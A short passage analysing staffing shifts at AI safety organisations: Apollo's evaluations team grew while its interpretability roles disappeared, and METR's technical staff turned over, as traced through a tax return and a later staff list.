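Apollo's own jobs shifted towards evaluation during the same period. In an earlier advertisement, Apollo named six people on its evaluations team and told applicants that they would sometimes work with the interpretability team. By October 2025, in the advertisement *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, the evaluations team had grown to eleven, including the original six, and the passage about colleagues no longer mentioned an interpretability team. Apollo now had fewer jobs for alignment researchers, but Goodfire and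 FAR.AI had hired at least three of the people who had held those jobs.

METR's departures are harder to follow. Its 2024 tax return, on ProPublica, names six members of technical staff. Only one of their surnames, Broadley, appears among the 25 people on METR's list of technical staff in autumn 2026. The other five may have left or moved into leadership or policy jobs. If most of them left, METR replaced much of its senior technical team in two years, and their next jobs could change the balance considerably. Five moves to alignment research would outnumber all the documented moves from Apollo, but AI safety as a whole would lose out if all five people joined product teams at AI companies.
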